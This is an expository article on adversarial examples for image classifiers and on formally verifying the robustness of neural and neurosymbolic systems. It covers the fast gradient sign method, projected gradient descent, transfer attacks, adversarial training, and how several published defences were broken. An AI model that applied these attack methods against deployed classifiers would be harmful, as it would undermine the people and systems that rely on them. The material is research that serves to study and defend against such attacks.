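# Adversarial brittleness of neural networks and formal robustness verification of probabilistic neurosymbolic systems

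## Robustness, testing and proof in systems that perceive and reason

A neural network is a mathematical function with many parameters, which a training procedure sets from examples. Networks recognise objects in photographs and read handwriting with high accuracy, yet a change to the input too small for a person to notice can make a correct answer wrong. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed to cause such an error. Formal robustness verification is the attempt to prove that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of a given input. This is harder for neurosymbolic systems, in which networks supply facts about the input and logical rules draw conclusions from those facts, because the network's errors become premises of the reasoning.

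### Scores, distances and local robustness

Each image in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, represented as a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A classifier takes such a list x and computes one score for each class, here the ten digits. Its answer f(x) is the class with the highest score.

A norm measures the size of the change between two images, and so how close they are. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For example, if a three-pixel image goes from (0.50, 0.20, 0.90) to (0.53, 0.20, 0.86), the changes are 0.03, 0 and −0.04, so the L-infinity norm is 0.04 and the L2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. The two norms can rank changes differently. In a 784-pixel image, shifting every pixel by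 0.1 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives 1 for both, so it is the larger change under L-infinity but the smaller one under L2.

The perturbation radius, written epsilon, is the largest change to the input that the analysis allows. Its value can be interpreted only if the norm and the pixel scale are stated. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) uses, among others, an L-infinity radius of 2/255 on small colour photographs. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this radius lets each value change by up to 2 in either direction. All inputs within the radius form the ball around the original input x. For L-infinity, this ball is a box, because each value can vary within its own interval independently of the others.

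Local robustness at a correctly classified input x then has a short definition:

f(x') = f(x) for every x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ epsilon.

The classifier is robust at x if the correct class scores higher than every other class throughout the ball, which means that its smallest lead over any rival at any point of the ball is positive. Finding this smallest lead exactly is NP-hard, and the known exact methods can need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Verifiers therefore often compute a lower bound on it instead.

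If the score for "7" stays above 3.1 everywhere in the ball and every other score stays below 2.8, then "7" leads by at least 0.3, which proves that the network classifies every image in the ball as "7". But suppose a verifier can only establish that the score for "7" stays above 2.9 and the score for "1" stays below 3.2. These bounds don't settle whether "7" always leads, because the image with the lowest score for "7" may not be the image with the highest score for "1", and "7" may be ahead in both.

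### Robust, accurate and reliable are different things

A classifier that answers "7" to every image is perfectly robust, because its answer never changes, but it is useless. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) contains a small constructed problem in which a classifier that always outputs "positive" has the lowest possible error under perturbation but a large error on ordinary inputs. For this reason researchers report certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that also have a certificate, a proof that local robustness holds at that input and radius. On a test set with equal numbers of each digit, the classifier that always answers "7" has an accuracy and a certified accuracy of 10 per cent.

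The two figures also trade off against each other in real networks. Kaulen and colleagues report that networks trained to be easier to certify generally do far worse on unchanged images than conventionally trained ones. Each training method has settings that favour either certification or accuracy on unchanged images. When the researchers compared methods across the full range of these trade-offs, recent advances were smaller than earlier papers had suggested, especially at larger radii.

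The definition also assumes that the right answer is the same everywhere in the ball, which no verifier checks. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes "irrelevant" perturbations, which leave the true class unchanged, from "relevant" ones, which change it. If the radius is large enough, the ball around a handwritten 3 includes images of an 8, and a classifier that still labels them "3" satisfies the definition but is wrong. Epsilon therefore has to be small enough to exclude relevant perturbations.

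A system can be reliable under ordinary noise without being locally robust. As Liu points out, noise from the environment usually has a form that does not depend on the particular input, whereas an adversary fits the change to the input. If a system gives the wrong answer for one image in a million within a ball, a camera whose random noise stays inside that ball will almost never produce the bad image. The system is reliable in ordinary use, but it is not locally robust, and an adversary needs only that one image. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, likewise note that a neurosymbolic system's resistance to natural noise does not imply resistance to an adversary. A certificate for a small radius also does not guarantee reliability in fog or with a tilted camera, because these shift many pixels at once by far more than 2/255 and the certificate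 does not cover images outside the ball.

### Looking for one bad point, or covering all of them

An attack searches the ball for a point where the network's answer is wrong, usually guided by the gradient of the network's scores. One such point disproves local robustness, and anyone can confirm it by running the network. A failed search is only weak evidence of robustness, because attacks are heuristic and, as Kaulen and colleagues note, can miss adversarial examples that exist. Random testing is weaker still. If one image in a million in the ball is misclassified, a thousand random tries would miss the error 99.9 per cent of the time.

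*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) distinguishes verification, which establishes a property for all inputs in a region, from testing, which checks one specific input. If pixel values can be any real numbers, the region contains infinitely many inputs, so a verifier analyzes whole ranges of values instead of trying each input in turn.

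A robustness verifier can prove robustness, find a counterexample or return an inconclusive result, outcomes that *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) encodes as 1, −1 and 0 respectively. A verifier is sound if it never declares a non-robust input robust, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every case. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "inconclusive" would be sound. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), complete verifiers struggle to scale because their running time grows exponentially, and incomplete ones often fail on deep networks because their bounds become too imprecise.

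Attacks give an upper bound on the number of inputs on which a network is robust, and sound proofs give a lower bound. Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, an attack fools it on 150 of those, and a verifier certifies 700 others as robust. The number of images on which the network is both correct and robust is then between 700 and 800, since neither the attack nor the verifier settles the remaining 100.

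The scoring of the field's annual contest shows how seriously its members take a false proof. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) set out the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consists of a network, a property such as local robustness at one image, and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong result loses 150 points. The true answer is generally not known beforehand, so when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a counterexample that works.

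Verification contests have had to decide how closely a counterexample must meet a problem's stated conditions. Because computers round numbers, a point very close to the boundary between two classes can fall on either side depending on the software that runs the network. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that missed the conditions by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. In 2026 the input had to meet its conditions exactly. A counterexample whose output met its conditions only to within 0.0001 still earned full points, but the organisers no longer used it to penalise a tool that had reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact real arithmetic, which no running network performs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a paper on verifying deployed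 networks, calls the exact function the "theoretical" network. A proof about that function applies to the deployed program only if the verifier also accounts for rounding.

### Networks that feed rules

In a probabilistic neurosymbolic system, a neural network assigns probabilities to symbolic concepts in the input, such as "red light" or "the digit is 7". Rules written by people then combine these into the probability of an answer. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) introduced DeepProbLog, a widely used language for building such systems. It extends ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts carry probabilities, by letting a neural network supply some of those probabilities.

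The standard illustration of probabilistic neurosymbolic systems is the addition of two handwritten digits, which *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) calls the canonical benchmark of the field. The input is a pair of MNIST images, and the answer is the sum of the digits they show. The network only has to recognise single digits. A rule then defines the sum as Z if the left image shows N1, the right image shows N2, and Z is N1 + N2.

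Write c for a possible world, that is, one complete assignment of values to all concepts, and K for the knowledge in the rules. The network gives p(c | x), the probability of each world given the input. K fixes which answer follows in which world. The probability of an answer y is then

p(y | x) = the sum of p(c | x) over all possible worlds c in which y follows from K.

(Where the rules exclude some worlds altogether, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, also divide by a constant so that the probabilities of the answers add up to 1. In addition every world has exactly one sum, and the constant is 1.)

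*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), the extended version of the DeepProbLog paper, gives an example that calculates the probability that the digits in two images sum to 1. The left image shows a 0 and the right image a 1. The network gives the left image a probability of 0.8 of being 0 and 0.1 of being 1, and the right image 0.2 of being 0 and 0.6 of being 1. Of the hundred possible worlds, one for each pair of digits, only 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 have the sum 1, so its probability is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50. Each further digit multiplies the number of worlds by ten, so DeepProbLog compiles the rules into a compact arithmetic circuit that computes the same total without listing every world.

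People build such systems partly because rules reduce the amount of training data needed. DeepProbLog learns from pairs of digit images labelled only with their sum, and Manhaeve and colleagues compared it with an ordinary network that had to learn the sums directly. With 30,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog was 97.2 per cent accurate and the network 93.5. With 3,000 pairs the figures were 92.2 and 78.3, and with 300 they were 67.2 and 23.6, though at that size DeepProbLog's results varied widely from run to run. They attribute the gap to the ordinary network having to learn a hundred combinations of digits, while DeepProbLog's network only has to tell ten digits apart. DeepProbLog's digit reader also worked on sums of two-digit numbers without further training, with 93.4 per cent accuracy. Marconato and colleagues list two other advantages of such systems, that an answer can be traced back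 to its concepts and that an answer contradicting the rules gets probability zero.

That last benefit does not make a system robust. The rules of addition exclude a sum of 25 from two digits, but if the network misreads an 8 as a 3, the resulting sum is wrong and still obeys the rules. Corallo and colleagues observe that people have often considered neurosymbolic systems robust by design, on evidence that does not concern adversaries. A system can also obey the rules when its concepts don't mean what their names suggest. In another experiment, Manhaeve and colleagues trained a network on triples of images in which the third digit was the sum of the other two. Without a corrective term in training, the network soon read every image as 0, so the result was again a constant classifier. Its readings always satisfied the rule because 0 + 0 = 0. This is called a reasoning shortcut, in which a system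 gets answers that are right by the rules while its concepts are wrong.

Robustness for these systems has to be defined in terms of the final probability. For each answer y, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, seek the lowest and highest values that p(y | x') takes as x' ranges over the ball. If the lowest value for the correct answer is above the highest value for every other answer, the system is robust at x. For a yes-or-no question, or for answers that exclude one another, it is enough that the probability of the correct answer stays above 0.5. Suppose that throughout the ball the network gives the left image a probability of at least 0.90 of being "0" and the right image a probability of at least 0.85 of being "1". Then the sum 1 has a probability of at least 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, and all other sums together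 have at most 0.235, so the system is robust at x.

Checking the digits separately is not enough to verify the sum. Suppose some x' in the ball gives the left image probability 0.6 for "0" and 0.4 for "1", and the right image 0.6 for "1" and 0.4 for "2". The most probable reading of each digit is still correct. But the sum 1 now has probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, while the sum 2 arises in two worlds and has probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the system answers 2.

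## An image classifier fooled by a small step along its gradient

Spammers and malware authors adapt their work to get past filters, so security researchers had reason to study attacks on learned classifiers early. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, presented in 2013 and posted online later, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. Each detector counted how often about 100 keywords occurred in a file and turned the counts into a score, with high scores meaning "malicious". Deleting an object tends to corrupt a PDF but adding one is easy, so the attack could only raise the counts. At each step it used the score's gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each count rises, to find the additions that would lower the score fastest. A linear detector, whose score is a weighted sum of the counts, missed almost every malicious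 file after 5 to 10 additions.

Neural networks seemed much harder to evade because their score was almost flat around most malicious files, so the gradient gave the attack no direction to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards known harmless ones, the attack began to make progress, which showed that the networks were still vulnerable.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that image classifiers fail under changes nobody can see. For each picture, they chose a wrong class and used an optimiser to search for the smallest change that made the network assign the picture to that class. On photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, the original and altered versions looked the same. On MNIST, the network still classified about half the digits correctly under random noise that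 made them barely readable, but it misclassified all of them under the far smaller constructed changes.

### The worst step for a weighted sum

That search was slow. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced it with a single step derived from the arithmetic of weighted sums.

Take a linear classifier that chooses between two digits by the sign of a score w·x, the sum of every pixel value x_i times its weight w_i. An attacker adds a change δ_i to pixel i, and no change may exceed epsilon in size. The score then moves by w·δ, the sum of the products w_i × δ_i. Each product involves only one pixel, so the attacker can choose the changes one at a time. The product w_i × δ_i is largest when δ_i has size epsilon and the same sign as w_i, and it then equals epsilon × |w_i|. Hence

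largest rise of the score = epsilon × (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_n|), reached at δ = epsilon × sign(w).

The opposite step, −epsilon × sign(w), produces the largest fall.

Suppose the image has 784 pixels, every weight has size 0.1 and epsilon is 0.03. The worst step shifts the score by 784 × 0.1 × 0.03, or about 2.35. Now suppose the attacker tosses a coin for each pixel to decide whether to raise or lower it by 0.03. Each pixel contributes +0.003 or −0.003 to the score, and most of these contributions cancel. Their sum averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.003 × √784 = 0.084. The deliberate step moves the score 28 times as far, 28 being the square root of 784. If the correct digit led with a score of 1.0, the deliberate step would take it to −1.35, while random noise would need a fluctuation of almost twelve standard deviations just to reach zero. Yet the two changes have the same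 size in both the L-infinity and the L2 norm. (On real digits the formula overstates the damage somewhat, because a black pixel can't get any darker and the attacker loses that part of the step.)

The norm determines what the worst change looks like. The attack on the PDF detectors limited the total number of added keywords, which is an L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all changes. Under such a limit, the attacker does best by putting the whole change into the single feature with the most favourable weight. Against the linear detector, Biggio and colleagues' attack kept adding one keyword, usually "/Linearized", until its count reached the permitted maximum, and then moved on to the next. An L-infinity limit applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker changes them all.

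A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to a given image a weighted sum approximates it, with the gradient supplying the weights. Let J(x, y) be the loss that training tries to reduce, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class y a low probability. The one-step attack, which Goodfellow and colleagues named the fast gradient sign method, is

x' = x + epsilon × sign(∇J(x, y)),

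where ∇J is the gradient with respect to the pixels. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training performs for the network's parameters.

For a linear model that separates 3s from 7s, the step is the most damaging change of its size. At epsilon = 0.25, it raised that model's error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. On all ten digits, a linear classifier misclassified 99.9 per cent of the attacked images and a deeper network 89.4 per cent, and the deeper network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6 per cent. A step of 0.25 is large, but the researchers justified it by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, so people can easily read the altered digits. Photographs needed a much smaller step, and one of 0.007, about the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store, changed the answer of the ImageNet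 classifier GoogLeNet from "panda" to "gibbon".

### Many small steps

The gradient describes the slope of the loss at one point. If the slope changes within the ball, a single long step can overshoot or go in a poor direction. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore took many short steps and recomputed the gradient after each. The method, projected gradient descent, starts at a random point in the ball and repeats

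x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α × sign(∇J(x_t, y)) ),

where α is the step length and Π moves any point that has left the ball back to the nearest point inside it. For an L-infinity ball this only means clipping each pixel. If a pixel started at 0.50, epsilon is 0.03 and the steps have pushed it to 0.54, the projection returns it to 0.53.

How robust a network appears depends on how hard the attacker tries. The following figures are for one network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The radius is 8/255.

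| How the attacker computes the change | Accuracy on the resulting images |
|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| One step, using the network's own gradient | 56.1% |
| 7 steps, using the network's own gradient | 50.0% |
| 20 steps, using the network's own gradient | 45.8% |
| 7 steps, using a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| 7 steps, using a copy with conventional training | 86.0% |

Robust accuracy is the accuracy that remains under attack. If the attack leaves already wrong answers unchanged, a fall from 87.3 to 45.8 per cent means an attack success rate of (87.3 − 45.8) / 87.3, or 47.5 per cent. Testing with only the one-step attack would have overestimated robust accuracy by ten points.

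Mądry and colleagues tested whether a better search would find much stronger attacks by restarting theirs from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were similar, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also acknowledged that isolated points with a far higher loss might exist. Restarting one algorithm 100,000 times can't exclude such points, because every restart depends on the same kind of gradient. If a network's gradients are uninformative, as they were for the PDF detectors, all the restarts can fail.

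Simple arithmetic can also show that a claim of robustness is implausible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an earlier paper, which tried only the one-step attack, had reported 70 per cent accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 0.7.

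### Training on attacked images

One remedy is to train the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues gave half the weight in the training loss to ordinary digits and half to versions attacked with the one-step method, recomputing these as the network changed. The error rate on one-step adversarial examples fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, and errors on ordinary digits fell slightly too. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped. The error rate on attacked images was 86.2 per cent with one kind of noise and 90.4 per cent with another, because random changes to 784 pixels largely cancel, as calculated above, and so rarely produce a difficult image for the network to learn from.

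The figure of 17.9 per cent holds for the one-step attack only. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step examples with a large radius, the networks learned to handle that narrow set of images and remained defenceless against projected gradient descent. They replaced the one-step examples with the multi-step attack, and stated the aim as a problem with two levels:

choose the parameters that minimise the average, over the training images, of the largest loss within the ball.

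In adversarial training, the attack approximates the inner part, "the largest loss within the ball", and an ordinary training step then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss at the point the attack found. With seven attack steps before each adjustment, this needs roughly eight times the computation of conventional training.

Adversarial training worked well on MNIST. At a radius of 0.3, the network correctly classified 89.3 per cent of digits under the strongest attack. Its accuracy on unchanged digits was 98.8 per cent, against 99.2 per cent for a conventionally trained network. Robustness dropped sharply beyond the radius used in training. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced accuracy on unchanged photographs more, from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent, and the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked photographs.

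Small networks that could learn to read digits with conventional training learned nothing under adversarial training. They gave every image the same class, which made them perfectly robust but useless. Larger networks did better. Mądry and colleagues reasoned that a boundary separating whole balls has to be more complicated than one separating single points, and that a network needs more capacity to represent it.

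The trade-off between accuracy and robustness has persisted in later work. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, varied the weight that training gave to robustness in two sizes of network on CIFAR-10. In both, more weight raised robust accuracy and lowered accuracy on unchanged images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured a robust accuracy of 61.6 per cent for adversarial training at 8/255. Their network and attack differ from those of 2017, so the rise from 45.8 per cent is not a reliable measure of progress, but almost four in ten images were still misclassified at a radius that people barely notice. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found adversarial examples within 2/255 for a newer architecture, the vision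 transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Their transformers were small and had no adversarial training, so the result doesn't show how much scale would help.

### Attacks that carry over to other networks

The last two rows of the table concern an attacker who cannot see the target's parameters. The attacker trains a substitute model and crafts an input that fools it, hoping the same input will fool the target. Biggio and colleagues gave their attacker only 100 PDF files, labelled by the target detector, to train a substitute. Evasion succeeded only slightly less often than with full knowledge of the target. Szegedy and colleagues showed that adversarial images made for one network could also fool networks with a different design or networks trained on a separate half of the data, although the images were much less effective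 against these other networks.

Different classifiers fooled by the same adversarial image tend to give the same wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of digits to fool a deep network, then ran a linear classifier on them. On the images that both classifiers got wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. If errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, two unrelated classifiers would agree about 11 per cent of the time. Some wrong digits are more common than others, so the true baseline is higher, but hardly high enough to explain the result.

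Keeping a model secret is therefore weak protection. Adversarial training protects better against transferred attacks than against direct ones. In the table, seven steps computed on a conventionally trained copy barely reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy. Any theory of why adversarial examples exist must also explain why they transfer. If they came from accidents in the training of one network, a second network should not make the same mistakes.

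### Are networks too linear, or images too large?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like weighted sums, a property that designers want because it makes training easier. They moved an image along the attack direction and recorded the network's scores for all ten digits. The scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answer stayed the same over a wide range of step lengths. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions, which helps to explain why two similar networks share them. Averaging twelve networks did not help, and the error rate was 91.1 per cent when the attack targeted the whole ensemble.

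The researchers also tested a strongly nonlinear model, a radial basis function network, which gives a class a high probability only near a stored prototype of it. It still misclassified 55.4 per cent of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2 per cent. This only partly supports the linear account, because the model is also a much weaker classifier and differs from an ordinary network in more than its linearity. When the researchers built deeper networks nonlinear enough to resist the attack, they could no longer get them to fit the training data. So none of these experiments changed linearity alone. The linear account explains well why such an easily computed step succeeds, but not why a network's weights point in directions that people find meaningless.

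A larger number of pixels widens the gap between the effects of deliberate and random changes, but it makes a classifier more fragile only if the weights don't shrink to match. If someone splits every pixel into four identical ones and divides each weight by four, the score of every image stays the same. The worst shift also stays the same, because four times as many pixels each count a quarter as much, while the effect of random noise falls by half.

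Another argument from dimension does not depend on the weights. If points are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, each coordinate is usually close to zero, with a standard deviation of 1/28, or about 0.036. Suppose a classifier is wrong only where the first coordinate exceeds 0.1, which happens for about one point in 400. Half of all points still lie within about 0.1 of an error, and 99.7 per cent lie within 0.2, although two random points are typically 1.4 apart. A tiny error rate is therefore enough to put an error near almost every input. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure, and Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, list several papers that use similar arguments to explain adversarial examples.

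Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, however, and it is unclear how much of the argument applies to them. The number of dimensions also can't be the whole cause, since training changes the outcome without changing that number. On the same 784-pixel MNIST images, at a radius of 0.3, Mądry and colleagues' conventionally trained network kept 6.4 per cent accuracy under the one-step attack, while their adversarially trained network kept 95.6 per cent.

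### Patterns that predict the class but mean nothing to people

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct class, and robust if it still does after the worst change an attacker is allowed to make. Conventional training rewards only usefulness. If photographs of cats share a faint texture that no person notices, a network will use it, and an attacker can then add that texture to a photograph of a dog to make the network label it a cat.

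Their main experiment tested whether such patterns exist in ordinary photographs. The researchers took a CIFAR-10 image, say of a dog, and changed it slightly until a conventionally trained network classified it as a cat. They put it into a new training set under the label "cat". To a person, every image whose label had changed looked mislabelled. They then trained a fresh network on the set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. When they had picked the target classes at random, the new network classified 63.3 per cent of the photographs correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for training on the original data.

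With random targets, the changes may have carried a little of the target class's visible content into the picture, and a follow-up by Gabriel Goh found a small leak of this kind. Such a leak is less likely to explain the result from a second version of the set, in which a fixed rule assigned each original class a target, so that, for example, every dog was labelled "cat". The visible shape of a dog then predicted "cat" perfectly in training, and a network that relied on it would label real dogs as cats in the test. The new network still scored 43.7 per cent. Much of what it learned must therefore have come from the faint changes, which must also occur in real photographs of the target class.

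The same idea explains transfer, because networks trained on similar data will learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

In the reverse experiment, they tried to remove the fragile patterns. They started from unrelated images and adjusted them until an adversarially trained network represented them internally in the same way as the original training images. A network trained conventionally on the adjusted images was somewhat robust, even though its training included no attacks. This result has held up less well. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 2.0 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for adversarial training. They found that the adjusted images still contained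 fragile patterns.

Crawford and colleagues also showed that some adversarial examples do not involve shared patterns. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and compared the copies' outputs on each image before and after the attack. If the outputs shifted about as much as they do between real photographs of the two classes, the attack had altered something that all of the networks use. If the outputs barely changed, the attack had exploited a quirk of the attacked network, which the researchers call an adversarial bug.

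The two kinds respond differently to the random crops, small rotations and colour shifts used in training. When the researchers applied these to attacked images, ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label 95.1 per cent of the time. Examples built not to transfer kept it 3.9 per cent of the time, and 85.7 per cent of them went back to the correct class. At small radii a sizeable share of successful attacks on conventionally trained networks were bugs, while at larger radii most used shared patterns. Adversarial training protected against both, although large enough changes could still manipulate the shared patterns. Crawford and colleagues suspect that the two kinds are ends of a continuous range, and their measure assumes that copies of a network learn much the same thing. Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes, and a later version of their paper cites a published response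 by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which no useful classifier could learn.

### Features that share too few dimensions

Ilyas and colleagues locate the fragile patterns in the data but do not describe how a network stores them, which is the starting point for a proposal from research on the inner workings of networks. A layer represents an image as a list of numbers, and each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with n numbers has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most images, a network can store many more than n features by letting their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement known as superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that turning one feature up changes the apparent level of every feature that overlaps with it.

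On ordinary images few features are active at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can increase it by raising many features slightly, just as the pixel attack changes many pixels slightly. Suppose 200 features each overlap with the direction for "cat" by 0.05. Raising each feature by 0.1 raises the reading for "cat" by 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1.0, although the image has not become more like a cat.

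Gorton and Lewis tested the connection between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions on tiny networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then restore them. When they made the features rarer in the training data, the networks packed more of them in and became more vulnerable, apart from one dip where the features had settled into opposite pairs. When they trained the same kind of network adversarially, it packed in fewer features. For a real image classifier, ResNet18, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, because they had no way to set the amount of superposition. They compared versions with different degrees of adversarial training and estimated superposition indirectly, by measuring how accurately a second, simpler model could reconstruct the network's internal numbers from a few features at a time. Reconstruction was better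 for the more robust versions, as one would expect if these contained less superposition, but adversarial training may also reduce something else that affects the measure.

Stevinson and colleagues built a task in which they could calculate the worst attack beforehand. Each input lists pieces of evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. Because this rule determines the correct class, they could confirm after every attack that the true class had not changed, which nobody can do as cleanly with photographs. The network passed each input through a bottleneck of fewer numbers than there were classes. They derived the most damaging change from the overlaps between class directions, and projected gradient descent found nearly the same one. The cosine similarity between the two changes was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means identical directions and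 0 means unrelated ones. When they widened the bottleneck to one number per class, a thousand attempts produced no adversarial example at any radius they tried.

The task also let them control how often an attack on one network worked on another. When the inputs were statistically independent, networks that started from different random settings arranged the classes differently, and 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in a way that left only one good arrangement, the networks converged on it and 98 per cent transferred. So networks trained on similar data can share weaknesses even when the images contain no fragile patterns, because the data also affect how the networks pack their features together.

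The evidence is weaker for photographs. Stevinson and colleagues put a bottleneck before the last layer of their vision transformers and examined how each successful attack changed the scores of classes other than the original and the wrong answer. An attack that turned a truck into a car, for instance, also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". When the bottleneck had two numbers, the overlaps between the directions of the ten CIFAR-10 classes predicted these side effects well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers the correlation fell to 0.16, yet those attacks also succeeded, so overlap in the last layer can't be the main reason they worked. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to produce adversarial examples but not necessary. Overlaps in earlier layers might explain some of the remaining attacks, but testing that requires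 knowing which features those layers store.

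## Defences that passed attack tests and were later broken

Adversarial training needs several times the computation of conventional training and lowers accuracy on unchanged images, so researchers have looked for alternatives. Many proposals supplement the classifier with a step that cleans the image first, a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, or randomness that an attacker can't predict. Their inventors typically tested them with gradient attacks and reported high robust accuracy. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that by early 2025, later analyses had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

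### Gradients that lead nowhere

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of rounding a classifier's scores very finely. The rounding barely changes the classifier's answers or which images it gets wrong. But a rounded score is flat between one step and the next, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. This is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient uninformative without removing the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Here an attacker can delete the rounding, or estimate the slope by comparing the scores at two points far enough apart.

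In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The defences' designers claimed that all nine could withstand an attacker who knows the whole network. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen of the newer defences they examined from major conferences. The table gives five examples from the two papers, all at an L-infinity radius of about 8/255.

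| Defence | Images | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy after re-evaluation | Re-evaluated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
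| Error-correcting codes | CIFAR-10 | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the encoding gives an attack no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran images through the real encoding but computed the gradient from a smooth function that approximates it. With these approximate gradients, they reduced the network's accuracy to 30 per cent, lower than the 47 per cent they measured for adversarial training without the encoding. The network had been trained on examples from an attack that the encoding weakened, so it never learned to resist a stronger one.

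One defence randomly resizes and pads the image each time it is classified, so a gradient computed for one random draw is little help in attacking the next. Its inventors had dismissed an attack over many draws as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many draws, and their attack worked on every image, even when they counted a success only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

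PixelDefend cleans each input by using a model of ordinary images to make it more probable. Backpropagating through the many cleaning steps takes a lot of computation, and the gradient shrinks along the way. But the cleaned image closely resembles the original, so Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient as if cleaning left the image unchanged, while still applying the cleaning step when they ran the classifier.

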